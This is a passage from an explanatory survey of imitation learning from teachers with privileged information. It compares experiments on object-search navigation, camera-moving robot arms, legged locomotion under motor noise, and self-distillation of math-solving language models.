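Meher and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which they changed the teacher but kept the student and the training method fixed. The student, Uni-NaVid, is a model that turns video and a written instruction into movements. It has to find objects within a limited number of steps, and an object counts as found when the agent comes within 1.5 metres of it with the camera pointing roughly towards it.

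They compared three experts:

- The *fully informed expert* knows where every target is and plans the best route between them.
- The *room-level expert* knows the rooms and doorways it has seen, but not what is in rooms it has not entered. It estimates their value from experience in other buildings.
- The *frontier expert* heads for the edge of the explored area and tries to cover the building.

Meher and colleagues trained a separate student for each expert, using the same scenes, step limits and number of examples. They then tested each student in 100 episodes per step limit, spread over ten unseen buildings. The table shows the percentage of reachable targets found.

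| | 150 steps | 400 steps | 800 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed expert | 91.3 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Room-level expert | 45.7 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| Frontier expert | 24.4 | 52.1 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| Student of the fully informed expert | 28.3 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 65.5 |
| Student of the room-level expert | 31.6 | 58.0 | 64.5 | 72.7 |
| Student of the frontier expert | 25.6 | 44.5 | 54.6 | 68.5 |
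| Same model without this training | 28.3 | 35.5 | 38.8 | 44.8 |

With 150 steps, knowing where the targets are raises an expert's score by 45.6 points, but the student gains none of that advantage. The student of the fully informed expert finds 28.3% of the targets, the same share as before training. The student of the room-level expert does slightly better, although its teacher finds half as many targets as the fully informed one.

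Having less information doesn't by itself make a teacher better, because the teacher must also search well. The frontier expert has no hidden knowledge to leak into its demonstrations, yet its student beats the fully informed expert's student only at 2,000 steps. The room-level expert meets both requirements because it acts on what it has seen and has good expectations about what it hasn't.

Meher and colleagues are cautious about the cause, because their two main experts also plan in different units and move differently within rooms. The fully informed expert also keeps sweeping the building after it has found everything, until its steps run out, so its longer demonstrations contain a lot of movement that resembles searching. This may have given its student an advantage over the room-level student.

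Part of the difference also depends on how the students use the step limit. Each student is given a countdown of its remaining steps. When Meher and colleagues removed the countdown from the training examples, the room-level student's lead at 2,000 steps shrank from 7.2 points to 1.7. At 400 steps, the lead shrank only from 13.0 points to 9.4, so the 400-step result is the strongest evidence here that the searching expert teaches better.

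The 95% confidence intervals extend about 7 points either side of each student's score. They reflect variation between episodes, not between training runs, each of which took about 62 hours on four graphics processors. Meher and colleagues propose, but have not tested, two further experts that would separate the effect of an expert's information from that of its planning style. The room-level expert knows what every room contains, while the object-level expert knows only the objects it has seen.

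At 2,000 steps, the best student reaches 72.7%, compared with 98.0% for its teacher. Memory probably explains much of this gap. At the two longer step limits, 92–93% of the student's forward moves covered ground it had already crossed. The frontier expert, which keeps an explicit map, beats every student at those limits.

### What copying shortest paths can teach

Imitating a fully informed expert can still teach a student something useful, which may explain why SPOC, which learned to find objects in real buildings by imitating only shortest paths, seems to contradict these results. In the experiment by Meher and colleagues, the fully informed expert's student gained 0 points over the untrained model at 150 steps, 9.5 at 400, 19.8 at 800 and 20.7 at 2,000. It apparently learned little about where to go first, but a good deal about how to keep finding objects when it had time to move through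 several rooms.

Several features of buildings can lead a learner to search even though it only copies shortest paths. Objects tend to be in particular rooms. If the shortest path to a mug usually leads into a kitchen, the learner can follow the average path over the training buildings towards kitchens without knowing where the mug is. Moving through a doorway also shows the learner the next room, so it doesn't need a separate action to look.

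How the learner trains may also matter. Self-delusion can help a learner trained on recorded shortest paths, as it did in the lighthouse corridor, because the learner keeps going in one direction and sees more of the building. The object-navigation imitator that found its target in only 13.6% of episodes had trained on-policy, which may have made it hesitate between directions. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the training method, because the studies also differ in their training data, networks and buildings.

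An agent can succeed after copying shortest paths even if the teacher's extra knowledge made it perform worse than it could have. Measuring that loss requires training the same agent on a competent teacher that has to search, then comparing the results.

### Robots that need to move a camera

In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested expert distillation on a simulated robot arm that had to find and pick up an object. The arm's only camera was on its wrist. The informed expert knew the object's position and reached straight for it, and a second policy learned to copy the expert from the camera images.

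The copy's success rate rose quickly at first but levelled off at 80%. The copy had learned to move towards the centre of the workspace, where the camera could see most of the places the object might be. It failed when the object was in a corner outside the camera's view. Averaging the expert's reaches would produce roughly this movement, and in this workspace the centre happened to be a fairly good place to look from.

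Their own method, asymmetric advantage weighted regression (AAWR), learned to scan the workspace and reached 100%. It also uses hidden information during training, but to judge the learner's actions instead of to supply the actions. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,h,a)}{\beta}\right)\log\pi(a\mid h)\right],$$

where the actions come from demonstrations and the learner's own attempts. The *advantage* $A(s,h,a)$ is how much better action $a$ turns out than the average action in the same situation, if the learner then carries on as it has been doing. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favours better actions.

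This differs from imitating an informed expert's values because $A$ refers to what the *learner* earns afterwards. In the exact tiger problem, suppose a learner listens 10% of the time and then opens the safe door, and otherwise guesses. Listening earns 99, while the learner's average is $0.1\times99+0.9\times50=54.9$, so listening has an advantage of 44.1. With $\beta=20$, one update raises the probability of listening from 10% to about 17%.

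If $\beta$ is below about 1.4, the exponential gives guesses more weight than listening even though half of them fail, because a lucky guess has an advantage of 45.1, slightly more than listening has. The learner must also already listen sometimes. In the robot task, Hu and colleagues started from 100 imperfect demonstrations, and the robot discovered the scanning behaviour during 900,000 steps of practice. The 20-point difference between the methods thus reflects practice with a reward as well as a different use of hidden information.

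They also ran four search tasks on a real robot arm. In each, a learned policy had to find a toy on cluttered shelves and hand control to a general-purpose grasping model. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended with the toy in the gripper.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | AAWR |
|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf, toy pineapple or duck (first set-up) | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| Bookshelf, toy pineapple or duck (second set-up) | 16.7 | 44.4 |
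| Shelf and cabinet | 15.0 | 40.0 |
| Two shelves and cabinet | 15.0 | 50.0 |

These trials are weaker evidence about informed experts, because the cloned policies copied successful demonstrations collected for the task, not an expert that the experimenters had given the toy's position. AAWR also learned from rewards, and from object detections that the cloned policies did not use. Hu and colleagues note, however, that a person operating the robot can usually see the shelves directly. To demonstrate a real search, the operator has to look only through the wrist camera, which is awkward.

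AAWR also beat cloning in a simulated task where the camera always showed the object, so some of its advantage does not come from searching. Hu and colleagues suggest that exact positions make it easier to learn which actions are good, because the part of the system that evaluates actions does not have to locate the object in the image.

### Why informed teachers work well for walking

A walking robot also lacks information that its teacher has, but it can usually recover that information without taking extra actions to gather it. For example, it can compare two camera images taken a moment apart to tell how fast a leg is moving, which a single image doesn't show. Similarly, if its body's tilt is 10 degrees in one reading and 11 degrees a fiftieth of a second later, the body is turning at 50 degrees per second. The learner is then nearly certain of its state, so the expert's labels seldom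 conflict.

*Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) tests the same training methods on tasks where the agent must seek out hidden information and tasks where it need not. In a lunar-landing task with the craft's velocities hidden, DAgger did well because a few recent angles reveal them. In another task, a car must reach a flag on the left or the right, and can find out which side only by first driving to a different flag. As in Tiger Door, the informed expert never makes this detour.

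In a maze where the best route was much the same with and without the full map, plain behaviour cloning beat both ADVISOR and the method that Nguyen and colleagues designed to combine imitation with reward. Methods that correct for an informed teacher can therefore do worse when there is little to correct. In another task, a robot finger had to find the larger of two bumps. When Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty of 100 for settling on the larger bump without having touched the smaller one, reinforcement learning without the expert beat both methods that combined imitation with reward. The expert went straight to the larger bump, so its guidance now led towards the penalty.

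Song and colleagues trained policies to make simulated two-legged, dog-like and humanoid bodies walk using images, usually the three most recent. When the motors did exactly what the policy commanded, DAgger with an informed expert reached the best final performance on all three bodies and took less computing time than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning kept up on the two-legged body, which was the easiest, but fell behind on the humanoid and the dog.

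They then added random noise to the motors. As the noise grew, reinforcement learning increasingly outperformed DAgger on the humanoid and the dog. Giving the policy more past images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but didn't help DAgger.

Random noise in how the state changes can greatly increase the time a learner spends not knowing the state. Suppose each sensor reading reveals the full state 95% of the time and is blank otherwise. If the current state and action fully determine the next state, the learner can work out every later state from one clear reading, so it spends on average $0.05/0.95\approx0.05$ steps not knowing the state. If noise instead scrambles the state completely at every step, old readings are useless, and the learner is uncertain for about 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode.

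Song and colleagues prove both sides of this contrast for a model in which an observation identifies the state except with probability $\delta$. With deterministic movement, $S$ possible states, $H$ steps and a memory of $L$ observations, a close relative of DAgger loses at most

$$O(\delta)+2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$$

in total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. For $\delta=0.001$, $S=100$ and $H=1{,}000$, the second term is about 14 when $L=3$, so the bound is useless, but it falls to about 0.01 when $L=6$. With random movement, they construct a case where no memory is long enough. Every policy available to the learner then behaves differently from the expert by an amount that grows with $\delta H$ until it reaches a constant.

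Changing the teacher reduced the problem. Song and colleagues kept a body's motor noise fixed, trained experts under various noise levels, and had a student copy each one. Students did better copying some of the experts trained with extra noise than copying the expert trained at the true noise level, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. An expert that expects larger disturbances has reason to choose actions that work across a range of similar states, and a student unsure which of those states it is in can copy such actions. The effect disappeared when the motors had no noise.

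Most of these comparisons used five training runs per setting. The noise was artificial, and it changed both how uncertain the student was and how hard the bodies were to control. Song and colleagues also leave out tasks that need deliberate information gathering. The loss they measure comes from acting badly under uncertainty rather than from failing to gather information, so good results with informed teachers in walking don't carry over to a robot that has to search a cupboard.

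### Language models that learn from a copy shown the answer

Hossain and colleagues tested self-distillation on mathematics problems, with a worked solution in the teacher's prompt. It raised average accuracy on three sets of competition problems by 3.05 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 for one with 4 billion, and 0.14 for one with 8 billion. The solution helped the teacher most where the student was failing. When the smallest model continued from partway through one of its own failed attempts, it reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. On attempts that had gone well, the figures were 99% and 95%. Yet about 70% of the training took place on attempts that never reached a correct answer.

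The averaging result predicts that imitating such a teacher can make the student less certain of its next word. For the smallest model, the teacher's next-word entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.46 on unsuccessful attempts and 0.30 on successful ones. Over 100 training steps, the student's attempts grew longer and the share that reached a correct answer fell from 33% to 23%, although the student's benchmark accuracy rose. The fall doesn't establish that the student became less certain, because most of the unsuccessful attempts reached a length limit.

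When Hossain and colleagues trained only on attempts that had reached the correct answer, all three models gained between 3.2 and 3.8 points. This suggests that a teacher's labels are more useful where its extra knowledge makes less difference. But the new method also generated eight attempts per problem and chose the shortest correct one, so it also taught the model to finish within the limit. Between the two smaller models, the teacher's advantage on failed attempts fell from 40 points to 17, so the larger one had less to learn from a teacher that had seen the solution. The shrinking gain from ordinary self-distillation therefore doesn't mean that hidden information does more harm in larger models.
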